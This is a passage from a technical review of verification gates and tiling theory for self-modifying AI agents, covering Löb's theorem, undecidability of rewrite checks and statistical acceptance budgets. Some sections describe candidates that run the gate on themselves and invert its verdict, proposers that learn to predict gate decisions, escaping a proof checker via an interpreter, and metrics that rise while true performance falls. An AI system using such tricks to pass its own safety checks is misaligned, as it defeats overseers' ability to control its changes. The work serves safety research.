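Löb's theorem applies to proof, and beliefs held with less than full certainty behave differently. Step 1 of the theorem's proof combines two provable statements to get a third, but combining two probable statements can give a less probable one. If an agent assigns 90% to A and 90% to "if A, then B", the probability of B may be as low as 80%. Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, concludes that the Löbian obstacle does not arise for probabilistic self-trust.

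Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) built a system of this kind in *Logical Induction*. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. The probabilities can be treated as market prices for tickets that pay 1 if the statement is true. By definition, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. If an inductor kept making the same kind of mistake, some trader could make such profits.

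Garrabrant and colleagues derive a theorem about self-trust from this condition. The inductor already gives a statement a probability of at least about 90% on the assumption that it will later give that statement more than 90%, and it does not have to know what its later calculations will be. For instance, if it assigns a 50% chance to its later probability exceeding 90%, it must assign at least about a 45% chance to that happening and the statement also being true.

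The inductor does not provide certainty, and the theorem holds only in the limit. "About 90%" approaches exactly 90% as the inductor runs, but there is no general bound on how long this takes, so an agent considering a permanent rewrite cannot tell whether it has computed for long enough. The theorem also covers only later stages of the same algorithm, not a rewrite that replaces it. It concerns the agent's beliefs and does not show that the agent's later actions will serve its goals.

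### Tiling without proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximize expected utility instead of proving that an action will succeed. The paper describes its results as "mathematical sketches". The theorems have proofs, but some of the assumptions are very strong.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it saw its situation. In one of their examples, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. After heads, an ordinary agent sees no reason to pay, so before the toss it would prefer to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless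 agent pays anyway, so it doesn't need the rewrite.

The first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If utility depends only on outward behavior, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because its original policy could already include anything a modified agent would do. Everitt and colleagues make the same argument. Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because the agent has no later decisions to trust. Like Hibbard's result, the theorem also permits a rewrite when the agent is indifferent.

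Their third theorem is closer to the original problem. Here the agent makes each decision separately and knows its later decisions only as whatever its decision rule will produce. It still never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, but only under several conditions:

- Each rewrite changes the response to a single observation and cannot force further rewrites.
- A rewrite has no effect on utility except through behavior.
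- The agent's separate decisions do not work against one another. Suppose it earns $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other choice will be red with a probability above two-thirds, it picks red, and it would gain from a rewrite that made both choices green.
- The agent's estimate of how well its best later action will do is at least as high as if it already knew which action that was.

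Demski and colleagues compare the last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed draft, claims to weaken the condition by allowing an error whose average over time shrinks to zero. Even if the proof is right, the error could still be large at a single decision, and that decision could be the permanent rewrite.

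*Understanding Trust* also argues that an agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will not have seen all the consequences by any finite time. Demski and colleagues therefore expect realistic theorems to retain some limits on self-modification, especially for agents that learn.

They would like to extend the theory to agents with limited computing power by combining UDT with logical induction. One difficulty is that UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They conjecture some conditions that might overcome this, but they have not proved a tiling theorem for such agents.

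### Payor's lemma and Löb-safe logics

A related line of work looks for cooperation between agents that can verify one another. It uses Payor's lemma, which Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains with a group of people. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. According to the lemma, if S proves

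□(□x → x) → x,

then S proves x. In other words, if verifying the group's trustworthiness is enough to make everyone cooperate, then everyone cooperates.

The proof needs no self-referential sentence. The statement x → (□x → x) is true by logic alone, so S proves that □x implies □(□x → x). By the assumption, □(□x → x) implies x, so S proves □x → x, which means that the group is trustworthy. S therefore also proves □(□x → x), and the assumption yields x.

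*Comparing Payor & Löb* (Demski, 2026) contrasts Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma. By Löb's theorem, S can prove its trustworthiness about x only if it already proves x, which people usually take as bad news. Payor's lemma gives a way to prove x if the agents are designed to cooperate once they have verified their trustworthiness. A designer could try to build a successor that meets this condition. But the lemma does not help the archive's keeper, who has to approve a successor that acts on whatever proofs it finds.

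Payor's Lemma is proved, but Demski's attempt to extend it to probabilistic beliefs, in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, is tentative. He labels it "too good to be true?" and asks readers to check the mathematics.

Other work changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines logics of knowledge and belief that philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. The most popular sets of axioms run into Löb's obstacle, and Ahrenbach presents two that avoid it. Löb's proof uses only a few principles about □ and one self-referential sentence, so any logic that avoids the obstacle must lack at least one of these.

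It may also be possible to build a useful agent that never has to approve a successor equal to itself. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's late-2024 research agenda on tiling, suggests assuming a "fixed meta level", meaning that part of the learning algorithm never changes while the rest of the system becomes very capable. This resembles Weaver's proposal to restrict what the machine may rewrite. If the proof checker is outside the agent's reach, the agent never has to prove that a new checker is trustworthy. Its designers have to trust the original checker and make sure that the agent cannot bypass it. Omohundro's agent with the added interpreter, for example, would obey a ban on editing the checker but still escape the checker's control.

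## What a test that always finishes can decide

A Gödel machine can keep searching for a proof indefinitely because it runs its old program in the meantime. Most self-improving systems built today instead rely on an automated gate that must return a result in finite time. Moser and colleagues ask what such a gate can guarantee when the quality of a rewrite depends on everything the new program might ever do.

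In this model, an agent is a program p with a true score J(p), which may be impossible to compute. The gate V takes the old program p and a candidate replacement q, and always halts, either accepting or rejecting q. V is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts every such q.

According to Theorem 1, no gate is both sound and complete, even for a very simple score. This score, J(p), is 1 if p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

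### A candidate that runs the gate on itself

Suppose that a sound and complete gate V exists, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. The proof constructs a candidate q that works as follows:

1. It computes V(p, q), the gate's verdict on replacing p with q.
2. If the verdict is "accept", it outputs 0.
3. If the verdict is "reject", it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then J(q) = 0, so q is not an improvement and the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then J(q) = 1, so q is an improvement and the gate is not complete. The gate must give one of these verdicts, so it cannot be both sound and complete.

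The description of q refers to q itself, so the proof also has to show that such a program exists. This follows from Kleene's recursion theorem. For any mechanical procedure f that turns programs into programs, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). Here f takes a program e and writes a new program that runs V(p, e) and then behaves contrary to the verdict.

The proof depends on the gate always halting. If V ran forever on q, then q would never get past its first step, so it would never output 1. In that case q would not be an improvement, and not accepting it would be correct.

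For example, suppose a gate runs each candidate for 1,000 steps and accepts only those that output 1 in that time. To compute the verdict on itself, q has to simulate the gate, which simulates 1,000 steps of q. This takes q more than 1,000 steps, so the gate times out and rejects it. Later, q finishes its simulation, finds that the verdict was "reject" and outputs 1, which means the gate rejected an improvement.

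The same proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behavior and can take at least two different values. The score could be the expected reward in an environment, for example. Moser and colleagues also provide a version of their three theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

### How close this is to Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behavior, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is a property of behavior, so Moser and colleagues concede that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The lecture notes *The Recursion Theorem* prove Rice's theorem with the same kind of reversal. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024),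 in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, had also described a model that fools a verifier by running the verifier on the model's own code.

Moser and colleagues mainly add the application to rewrites. Their candidate is an extreme case of an agent that exploits its evaluator, because it is good only if the evaluator rejects it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem. The paper considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor have the same safety status. Gumbau Mezquita infers from this that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing.

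A rewrite rule can meet the conditions of the theorem even though some starting programs provably stay safe forever under it. For example, let "safe" mean that a program halts on every input. Suppose the rule adds 1 to a program's output on every input except 0, but turns any program that outputs 1 on input 0 into one that never halts. This rule meets the conditions of the theorem. Now start with a program that outputs 0 on every input. Each rewrite changes its behavior, but it still outputs 0 on input 0, so the rule never makes it unsafe. A short induction proves this.

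Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure settles every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also warns against reading too much into Rice's theorem.

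### Searching, randomness and secrecy

Theorem 2 shows that no gate can always pick an improvement from a list that contains one, if the gate must also always halt and never pick a candidate that is not an improvement. This holds even though the gate can read the code of the program that generates the list and does not have to judge every candidate.

In the proof, the list contains one candidate, q, and otherwise only copies of p. Candidate q runs the search procedure on this list and outputs 0 if the procedure picks q and 1 if it doesn't. The procedure therefore either picks q when q is no better than p or misses q when q is an improvement. Since only q could be an improvement, searching this list amounts to judging q, so Theorem 2 adds less to Theorem 1 than it might seem to.

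Randomness does not help (Proposition 1). Suppose a gate flips coins and, for each pair of programs, gives the right verdict with probability at least two-thirds. A deterministic program could run this gate on every possible sequence of flips (1,024 runs for ten flips) and return the more probable verdict. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

A designer could also hide the gate's code from whatever proposes the rewrites. This makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but it still exists. The proposer may learn to predict the gate's verdicts from past ones or from a reviewer's comments. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a fixed program, but the person may be wrong.

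### What time limits restore

Both guarantees become possible if the score counts only what a program does within a time limit. Let the bounded score J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The gate considers at most B proposals and limits the time for generating each one. It can then run p and each candidate for up to T steps and pick a candidate whose bounded score is higher than p's. By Theorem 3, this procedure always halts, never picks a candidate that fails to raise the bounded score, and always finds one that raises it if the list contains one and every proposal is generated in time. With 100 proposals and limits of a million steps for both generating and testing each one, the procedure simulates at most about 201 million steps.

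The self-referential candidate no longer causes trouble. The search procedure takes more than T steps, so a candidate that runs it cannot finish in time and gets a bounded score of 0. The limits can differ for each decision, as long as the gate can compute them before it starts.

Moser and colleagues extend this result to agents that interact with an environment (Proposition 3). They assume a fixed number of steps, finitely many actions and observations, a limit on the agent's computation at each step, and probabilities and rewards that are exact fractions. The gate can then calculate the expected reward by going through every possible history. With 10 possible observations and 20 steps, there may be 10²⁰ histories, so a decidable question can still take far too much computation to answer. Melo and colleagues make the same point about neural networks of fixed size. These always halt, so a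 verifier could check every input, but an input of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values.

If a program can only approximate the rewards, the gate cannot always determine whether one expected reward is greater than another or equal to it. It can instead accept a rewrite only when the approximations prove that the new program's expected reward is higher by a fixed margin. This rule is sound, but it misses smaller improvements.

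### A score that rises while the agent gets worse

Theorem 3 guarantees improvement only in the bounded score. Moser and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that the true score can fall at every step while the bounded score rises. For example, with ten tasks, the true score could be the number a program eventually gets right, and the bounded score the number it gets right within the time limit.

The original program, p₀, solves all ten tasks but takes too long on each. Each rewrite makes one slow task fast and breaks another slow task.

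| Program | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| p₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| p₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| p₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| p₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| p₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The broken task already counted as a failure because it timed out, so only the gain changes the bounded score. With 2k tasks, k rewrites raise the bounded score from 0 to k but lower the true score from 2k to k. This happens even though the gate is sound and complete for the bounded score throughout and no candidate tries to deceive it.

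Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. An operator who still had p₀ could then restore it. If each rewrite had overwritten the previous program, the operator would have no earlier program to restore. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

A limit on the number of test inputs creates a similar blind spot. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of programs, each correct on exactly the inputs the gate tests at that stage and wrong on all others. Every program passes, even if the set of tests keeps growing. The result applies only to gates that evaluate a program by its behavior on finitely many inputs. A gate that inspected the code might well detect a program that treated the test inputs differently.

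### Giving up completeness

Theorem 1 rules out only gates that are both sound and complete. Either property is possible alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Soundness matters more when a rewrite cannot be undone. Wrongly accepting a rewrite may cause a permanent loss, while wrongly rejecting one leaves the old program running, usually with a chance to reconsider. In the worked example at the start, the loss was 10 units for missing a good rewrite and 100 for installing a permanent defect. But soundness protects the agent only if the new program waits for the gate's verdict before acting. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if it starts acting while the gate is still checking, it runs for a time without a certificate.

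A gate can still allow progress if it accepts only rewrites that come with a proof that the new program gives the same outputs as the old one. It could accept a faster sorting routine, for example. This gate does not meet the definition of soundness above, which requires a strictly higher score. But if the score depends only on outputs, the gate never accepts a worse program, which is the guarantee that safety requires.

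Another option is to accept a rewrite only if it comes with a proof, in a fixed and sound formal system, that J(q) > J(p). The gate only has to check the proof, which always takes finite time. Moser and colleagues class the Gödel machine as a design of this kind and show that any such gate misses infinitely many improvements. An algorithm could try all possible proofs and so list every pair of programs the gate would accept. But for some true improvements, J(p) is 0 only because p runs forever. No algorithm can list every program that runs forever, so no algorithm can list all the true improvements.

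A sound gate rejects at least one improvement, the self-referential candidate q. If the gate accepted q, q would be bad, so a sound gate must reject it, and that rejection makes q an improvement. Anyone who assumes that the gate is sound can conclude that q is an improvement, but if the gate accepted q on that basis, q would be bad. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves a related result. If a system never makes false claims, and people assume that it never does, then there are problems it cannot solve that a human can easily solve, with proof. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) likewise shows that any fixed sound verifier fails to certify some cases that comply with its policy.

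A gate that learns from experience can also make many more mistakes if it must be sound. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies programs that learn to check chains of reasoning, starting from a finite set of possible verifiers. Suppose there are 1,024 of them, one of which is always right, and the learner finds out after each decision whether it was correct. If it follows the majority, every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining verifiers, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. A learner that must never accept bad reasoning can accept only when all the remaining verifiers accept. In the worst case, each wrong rejection eliminates just one verifier, and the learner makes 1,023 mistakes.

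Making 10 mistakes is clearly better than making 1,023 if mistakes can be reversed. If they can't, one of the 10 could be a wrong acceptance that ruins the agent, while all 1,023 are missed opportunities. A gate for rewrites may learn even more slowly, because it seldom gets feedback on whether a rejected rewrite would have been good.

### Restricting what can be proposed

The self-referential candidate depends on the gate's verdict, so a designer can exclude it by removing that dependence. Moser and colleagues note that the proposer must then have no way to query the gate, see its verdicts or read its comments, which is a severe restriction.

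Writing the list of candidates without knowledge of the gate does not restore both guarantees, because the list can still be too hard to judge. Suppose the nth candidate runs the nth program in some standard numbering and then outputs 1. This candidate improves on p exactly when the nth program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every n.

A stronger restriction is to require candidates to be written in a language whose programs always halt. One such language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, and its programs compute the "primitive recursive" functions. A gate that can run every program in this language cannot be written in it, so no candidate can contain the gate. The gate can also decide any question about a program's outputs on a fixed, finite set of inputs by running the program on them.

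Questions about all inputs are harder. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, identifies exactly which properties an algorithm can decide for languages of this kind. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) shows that even for primitive recursive functions, no algorithm can always decide whether a program gives the same output on every input. Nor can any algorithm always decide whether such a program ever outputs a forbidden action.

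A designer can avoid this difficulty by allowing only rewrites built from parts and operations already proved safe. Melo and colleagues favor this approach and note that it still allows infinitely many systems. They also warn that a system may never halt if it runs a model that always halts inside a loop, as agent software does. To prevent this, they propose a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps.

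The system proposing changes must also be unable to edit the gate that accepts or rejects them. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes such a gate, which requires more than passing old tests before it accepts a rewrite. The gate has only 72 reachable inputs, so a program could check its five rules against every one. In a trial with a small model, accuracy on questions held back for testing rose from 20% to 70%. The exhaustive check shows that the gate follows its rules, but not that accuracy on those questions is what the designers ultimately want.

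## How risk adds up over many rewrites

Suppose an agent rewrites itself fifty times, and each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of ruining it for good. It survives all fifty with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. After a hundred rewrites the figure is 37%, and after five hundred it is below 1%.

The 1% is the product of two rates. If one proposal in five is ruinous and the gate accepts 5% of those, each proposal carries a 1% risk. Some results below bound only the second rate, and others bound the product.

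### The union bound

The chance that at least one of many rewrites is ruinous is at most the sum of their individual chances. This is the union bound. For any two events, the probability that at least one happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen, so it is never more than the sum. Applying this repeatedly extends the bound to any number of rewrites.

If each of fifty rewrites has a 1% chance of failure, the union bound puts the chance of at least one failure at no more than 50%. The actual chance is 39.5% if the failures are independent, and 1% if they all depend on one shared flaw, so that the rewrites fail together or not at all. Designers rarely know how failures are related, and the union bound holds in every case.

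If the risk per rewrite stays at 1%, the bound reaches 100% after a hundred rewrites and is no longer informative. An agent that rewrites itself forever needs the risk to shrink fast enough that the sum stays finite. The table gives the chance of survival when rewrite number k has the risk shown, assuming failures are independent.

| Risk at rewrite k | After 50 | After 1,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
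| 1% | 60.5% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/(k + 1) | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(k + 1)² | 51.0% | 50.05% | 50% |
| 0.05/[k(k + 1)] | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.1% |

The second risk shrinks towards zero, but its sum is infinite and the agent is eventually ruined. The last row limits the total risk to 5%, allowing 2.5% for the first rewrite, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the terms cancel in pairs and the infinite series of risks adds up to exactly 0.05.

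### What a stricter gate gives up

A gate can always accept fewer unsafe proposals by accepting fewer proposals overall. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Arsenios Scrivens asks whether it can do so indefinitely and still let the agent improve. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts proposal n if the proposal is unsafe, and tₙ the probability that the gate accepts it if the proposal is safe. Scrivens requires the δₙ to have a finite sum, and the tₙ to have an infinite sum so that improvements never stop.

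The first requirement is weaker than the paper claims. The paper calls a system that meets it "almost surely safe", which in mathematics means safe with probability 1. But a finite sum guarantees only a positive probability of never accepting an unsafe rewrite, provided that the system is never certain to accept one at any single step. In the third row of the table, the sum is finite and the agent has a 50% chance of ruin.

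The main theorem concerns a gate that sees only some features of a proposal, such as test scores or summary statistics. It assumes overlap: any set of feature values that safe proposals sometimes produce, unsafe ones sometimes produce too. Let L(x) be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the features x are for a safe proposal than for an unsafe one. If the gate accepts the set A of feature values, then

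tₙ = average over unsafe proposals of L(x) × 1_A(x),

where 1_A(x) is 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product by two separate averages. For any α greater than 1, it gives

tₙ ≤ (average of L^α)^(1/α) × (average of 1_A)^(1 − 1/α).

The average of 1_A over unsafe proposals is just δₙ. Writing C for the first factor and β for 1 − 1/α, the result is

tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β.

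So if the gate accepts fewer unsafe proposals, the most it can accept of the safe ones falls too.

Now suppose that δₙ is at most c/nᵖ for some p greater than 1, which makes its sum finite. Then tₙ is at most a constant divided by n^(pβ), and the sum of these bounds is also finite if pβ is greater than 1. For example, p = 2 and α = 3 give β = 2/3 and pβ = 4/3. A suitable β exists if the average of L^α is finite for some α above p/(p − 1). Theorem 1 states that, under this condition and such a power-law schedule, the expected number of safe rewrites that the gate ever accepts is finite.

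Scrivens states an exception, the schedule δₙ = 1/(n ln² n). Its sum is finite, but it shrinks so slowly that the sum of δₙ^β is infinite, and the impossibility proof fails. The conclusion also fails if the features of safe and unsafe proposals follow two overlapping bell curves, because the best gate on this schedule then accepts an unlimited number of improvements in expectation. An appendix extends the impossibility to every schedule with a finite sum when the distributions may change over time. That cannot be right, because distributions that may change include those that stay fixed, such as the two bell curves.

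### A million steps

Theorem 5 replaces the infinite series with a fixed number of steps N and a total budget B for the δₙ. It assumes two bell curves of equal width, with means Δ standard deviations apart. The best gate spends the budget evenly, and the sum of its true acceptance rates is

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

With a million steps, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, the gate may accept one unsafe proposal in a million, so its threshold has to be 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe mean. The safe mean is one standard deviation above the unsafe mean, so the threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the safe mean. About 87 safe proposals in a million clear it. Hölder's bound with α = 3 gives an upper limit of 272, about three times the actual number. Going from ten thousand steps to a million raises the total number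 of safe proposals accepted only from 33 to 87.

The separation matters much more than the number of steps:

| Separation | Most improvements in a million steps, budget 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,950 |
| 4 | 226,000 |
| 8 | 999,400 |

Scrivens emphasizes that for any fixed separation, the total grows more slowly than any power of N. At a separation of 8, though, that slowdown has hardly begun after a million steps, so whether the ceiling matters in practice depends on how well the gate's features distinguish safe rewrites from unsafe ones.

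The result also depends on how many proposals are unsafe, because the gate's two acceptance rates apply separately to safe and unsafe proposals. The figure of 87 improvements assumes that all million proposals are safe, while a budget of 1 means one expected false acceptance if all million are unsafe. If 81% are unsafe, the same gate accepts about 17 improvements and 0.8 unsafe rewrites on average. If only one proposal in 10,000 is unsafe, the gate can accept 1% of the unsafe ones with one expected mistake in a million steps. At a separation of 1, it then accepts about 92,000 improvements. Reducing the share of unsafe proposals may therefore help far more than tightening the gate.

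### Why the verifier escapes

Scrivens contrasts classifiers with a "ball verifier" that never accepts an unsafe proposal and still accepts some safe ones. It starts from a set of parameters θ₀ known to be safe by a margin m. If changing the parameters by a distance d can change the safety measure by at most L × d, where L now stands for a Lipschitz constant, then all parameters within m/L of θ₀ are safe. The verifier only has to measure the distance. In one experiment, a simulated robot stays at least 0.326 units from every obstacle and L is 44.57, so the verifier accepts any change smaller than 0.0073.

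The gates differ in the information available to them, though the paper presents the difference as a strict separation between classification and verification. Whether a program is safe depends on its parameters, so no set of parameters is both safe and unsafe, and the overlap assumption fails for any gate that has them all. It even fails for a single feature if that feature is the distance from θ₀. A classifier that accepts every proposal with a distance below m/L is the ball verifier. The theorem therefore shows that a gate must fail if its features never identify even a small region where everything is safe, but not that classifiers must fail in general.

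The theory comes from a single-author preprint, and so does its main experimental support. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested eighteen classifiers on a robot controller with 240 parameters. All eighteen failed the two conditions. Some took all 240 parameters as input, including a deep network that classified its training examples perfectly. Their failures cannot be instances of Theorem 1, because safe and unsafe parameter settings do not overlap. More likely, a thousand labelled examples were too few to learn the boundary. Most classifiers also ran at a fixed threshold, and a gate with a constant error rate fails the first condition regardless of its features.

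The overlap looks severe for simpler features. On three standard simulated robots, Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091. At a separation of 0.091 and a budget of 1, the formula allows fewer than two improvements in a million steps.

The ball verifier had an easier task than the classifiers because the random changes proposed to it were about thirty times smaller. If the changes had been as large as those given to the classifiers, it would have accepted fewer than one proposal in a million. In a comparison with matched changes, it accepted none.

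To go beyond one ball, the agent can move to a new point inside it, verify that point with a full, resource-intensive safety check, and draw a new ball around the point. Each move depends on the check and on the estimate of L, so errors can add up again. In a robot task with obstacles, one run in five produced 6 false acceptances in 400 checks, although the method is supposed to produce none.

Scrivens also applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model passed every safety check when the check used ten prompts, but with fifty prompts it failed 20 of 49 checks and was unsafe at the end of training. The ball accepted about three-quarters of the training steps in both cases, because whether it accepts a step depends on distance and not on the content of the safety check.

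### What "safe" meant in the GPT-2 test

The theoretical paper includes one test on a language model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Scrivens trained 147,456 additional parameters on Wikipedia text and then perturbed them at random. A perturbed model counted as safe if its perplexity on held-out text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, stayed below twice that of the trained model. The test did not check for harmful answers or actions.

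The trained model had a perplexity of 16.3, and the limit was 32.6. All 50 perturbations inside the ball were safe, and 8 of the 100 outside it were unsafe. Zero failures in 50 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

The test also did not check the formula it was meant to support. With a margin m of 16.31 and an estimated L of 0.168, the radius m/L is about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector. The result therefore shows only that small perturbations do little damage, which is a much weaker claim. If any of the eight unsafe models lay within 97 units of the original, the estimate of L was too low, even though it already included a fivefold safety factor.

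### Spending an error budget on statistical tests

A gate can also buy more evidence instead of judging every proposal from the same features. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof that a rewrite is an improvement with a statistical test. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The system proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
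2. It selects one and freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It reserves an error allowance αₖ for the test before seeing any results. With a total budget of 5%, this can be 0.05/[k(k + 1)], as in the first table.
4. It scores both versions on freshly drawn tasks and installs the candidate only if the test succeeds.
5. It records the allowance as spent, whatever the outcome.

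The number k counts the tests begun, including the failures, and a restart must not reset it.

One of the tests works like a series of bets. The system starts with a capital of 1. After each task, it subtracts the current version's score from the candidate's to get a number X between −1 and 1. It then multiplies its capital by 1 + λX, where λ is a fixed fraction such as 0.2. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the capital does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/αₖ is at most αₖ. The system can therefore check its capital after every task and stop as soon as it reaches that level. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary significance test. At the first attempt, αₖ is 0.025, so the capital has to reach 40. With λ = 0.2, this takes 21 tasks if the candidate wins every one by the full point. At the tenth attempt, the capital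 has to reach 2,200, which takes 43 such wins.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, the probability of ever installing a rewrite that is not an improvement is at most the total budget. The proof uses the union bound. Whatever happened before test k, a candidate that is no better passes it with probability at most αₖ, and the αₖ add up to no more than the budget. The tests need not be independent. Unlike Scrivens's δₙ, this bound limits the actual chance of a bad installation for any mixture of good and bad proposals, so nobody needs to know the base rate.

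The tasks in each test must be a fair sample. Wu and colleagues also put the evaluator, the test data and the record of spending in a protected layer that no candidate can change. Rewriting that layer would need a separate argument.

### Growing evidence and fixed evidence

The allowance shrinks towards zero here too, but the gate can remain useful because testing on more tasks separates good candidates from bad ones more clearly. Wu and colleagues give a sufficient sample size for a simple fixed-length test. The table applies this result to a candidate that is better by 0.02 per task, with a 90% chance of accepting it and a total budget of 5%.

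| Test number | Error allowance | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 59,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 126,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000000005% | 249,000 |

The millionth test needs only about four times as many tasks as the first, but halving the size of the improvement also quadruples the number of tasks needed.

If the evidence per test cannot grow, a limit like Scrivens's returns. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of acceptances is finite if the likelihood ratio of the evidence in each test has a fixed upper bound. This applies to any gate that sees at most 512 win-or-lose results per candidate. The bound on acceptances is then 2⁵¹² times the budget, which is too large to predict when improvement stops, but the chance of acceptance falls much earlier. For a candidate with an average gain of 0.1, their betting test succeeds 29% of the time at an allowance of 5% and 4.6% of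 the time at the allowance for the tenth test. No test limited to 512 results could succeed more than 14.6% of the time at the tenth test's allowance.

### What the budget bought in experiments

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues let a program choose how finely to divide the range when calculating integrals. There were 36 integrals and seven settings, so they knew exactly which changes were improvements. They ran each policy 2,000 times for 40 rounds.

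| Policy | Runs with a bad rewrite | Integrals solved at the end | Comparisons used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight quick comparisons only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Further test, 5% allowance every time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Further test, 5% budget in total | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Proper testing prevented the errors, but dividing a total risk budget across the rewrites worked no better than allowing a 5% risk of error each time. Under a stricter accuracy requirement, the quick comparisons alone produced no errors and reached the same result as the full procedure.

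The budget reduced errors in a set of artificial problems. Between 0.15% and 0.2% of runs contained a bad rewrite, compared with 3.4% to 4% when each test had its own 5% allowance. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that would have had no effect, and it also rejected more good changes. When the larger of two possible gains was 0.1, it accepted 0.3 improvements per run instead of 1.3. The union bound for forty tests at 5% is 200%, far above the 4% that occurred, but the bound still holds when the proposals are much worse than expected.

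The only real learning experiment with a valid test considered just two proposed rewrites. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, then proposed versions trained further at lower learning rates. In 25,000 draws, the first candidate was right where its predecessor was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the system installed it. For the second candidate, the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, and the system rejected it. This shows that the procedure runs, but two decisions are too few to measure a long-run error rate. Wu and colleagues no longer count several adoptions from earlier experiments as certified, because the available bounds do not support certification.

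Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds a larger agent around the same kind of gate. The design limits the chance of even one false acceptance. A common alternative in statistics limits the proportion of acceptances that are false, but a 5% limit would allow five permanent mistakes in a hundred accepted rewrites. Sengupta warns that the guarantees lapse once an agent generates its own data and its own evaluator, because the proofs assume that both come from outside. The bounds may still hold in that case, but nobody has proved it. On 52 programming tasks, the system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs. Sengupta left the gate for rewrites out of these live runs because it took too long, so the gains do not test it.

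### Small losses that every test permits

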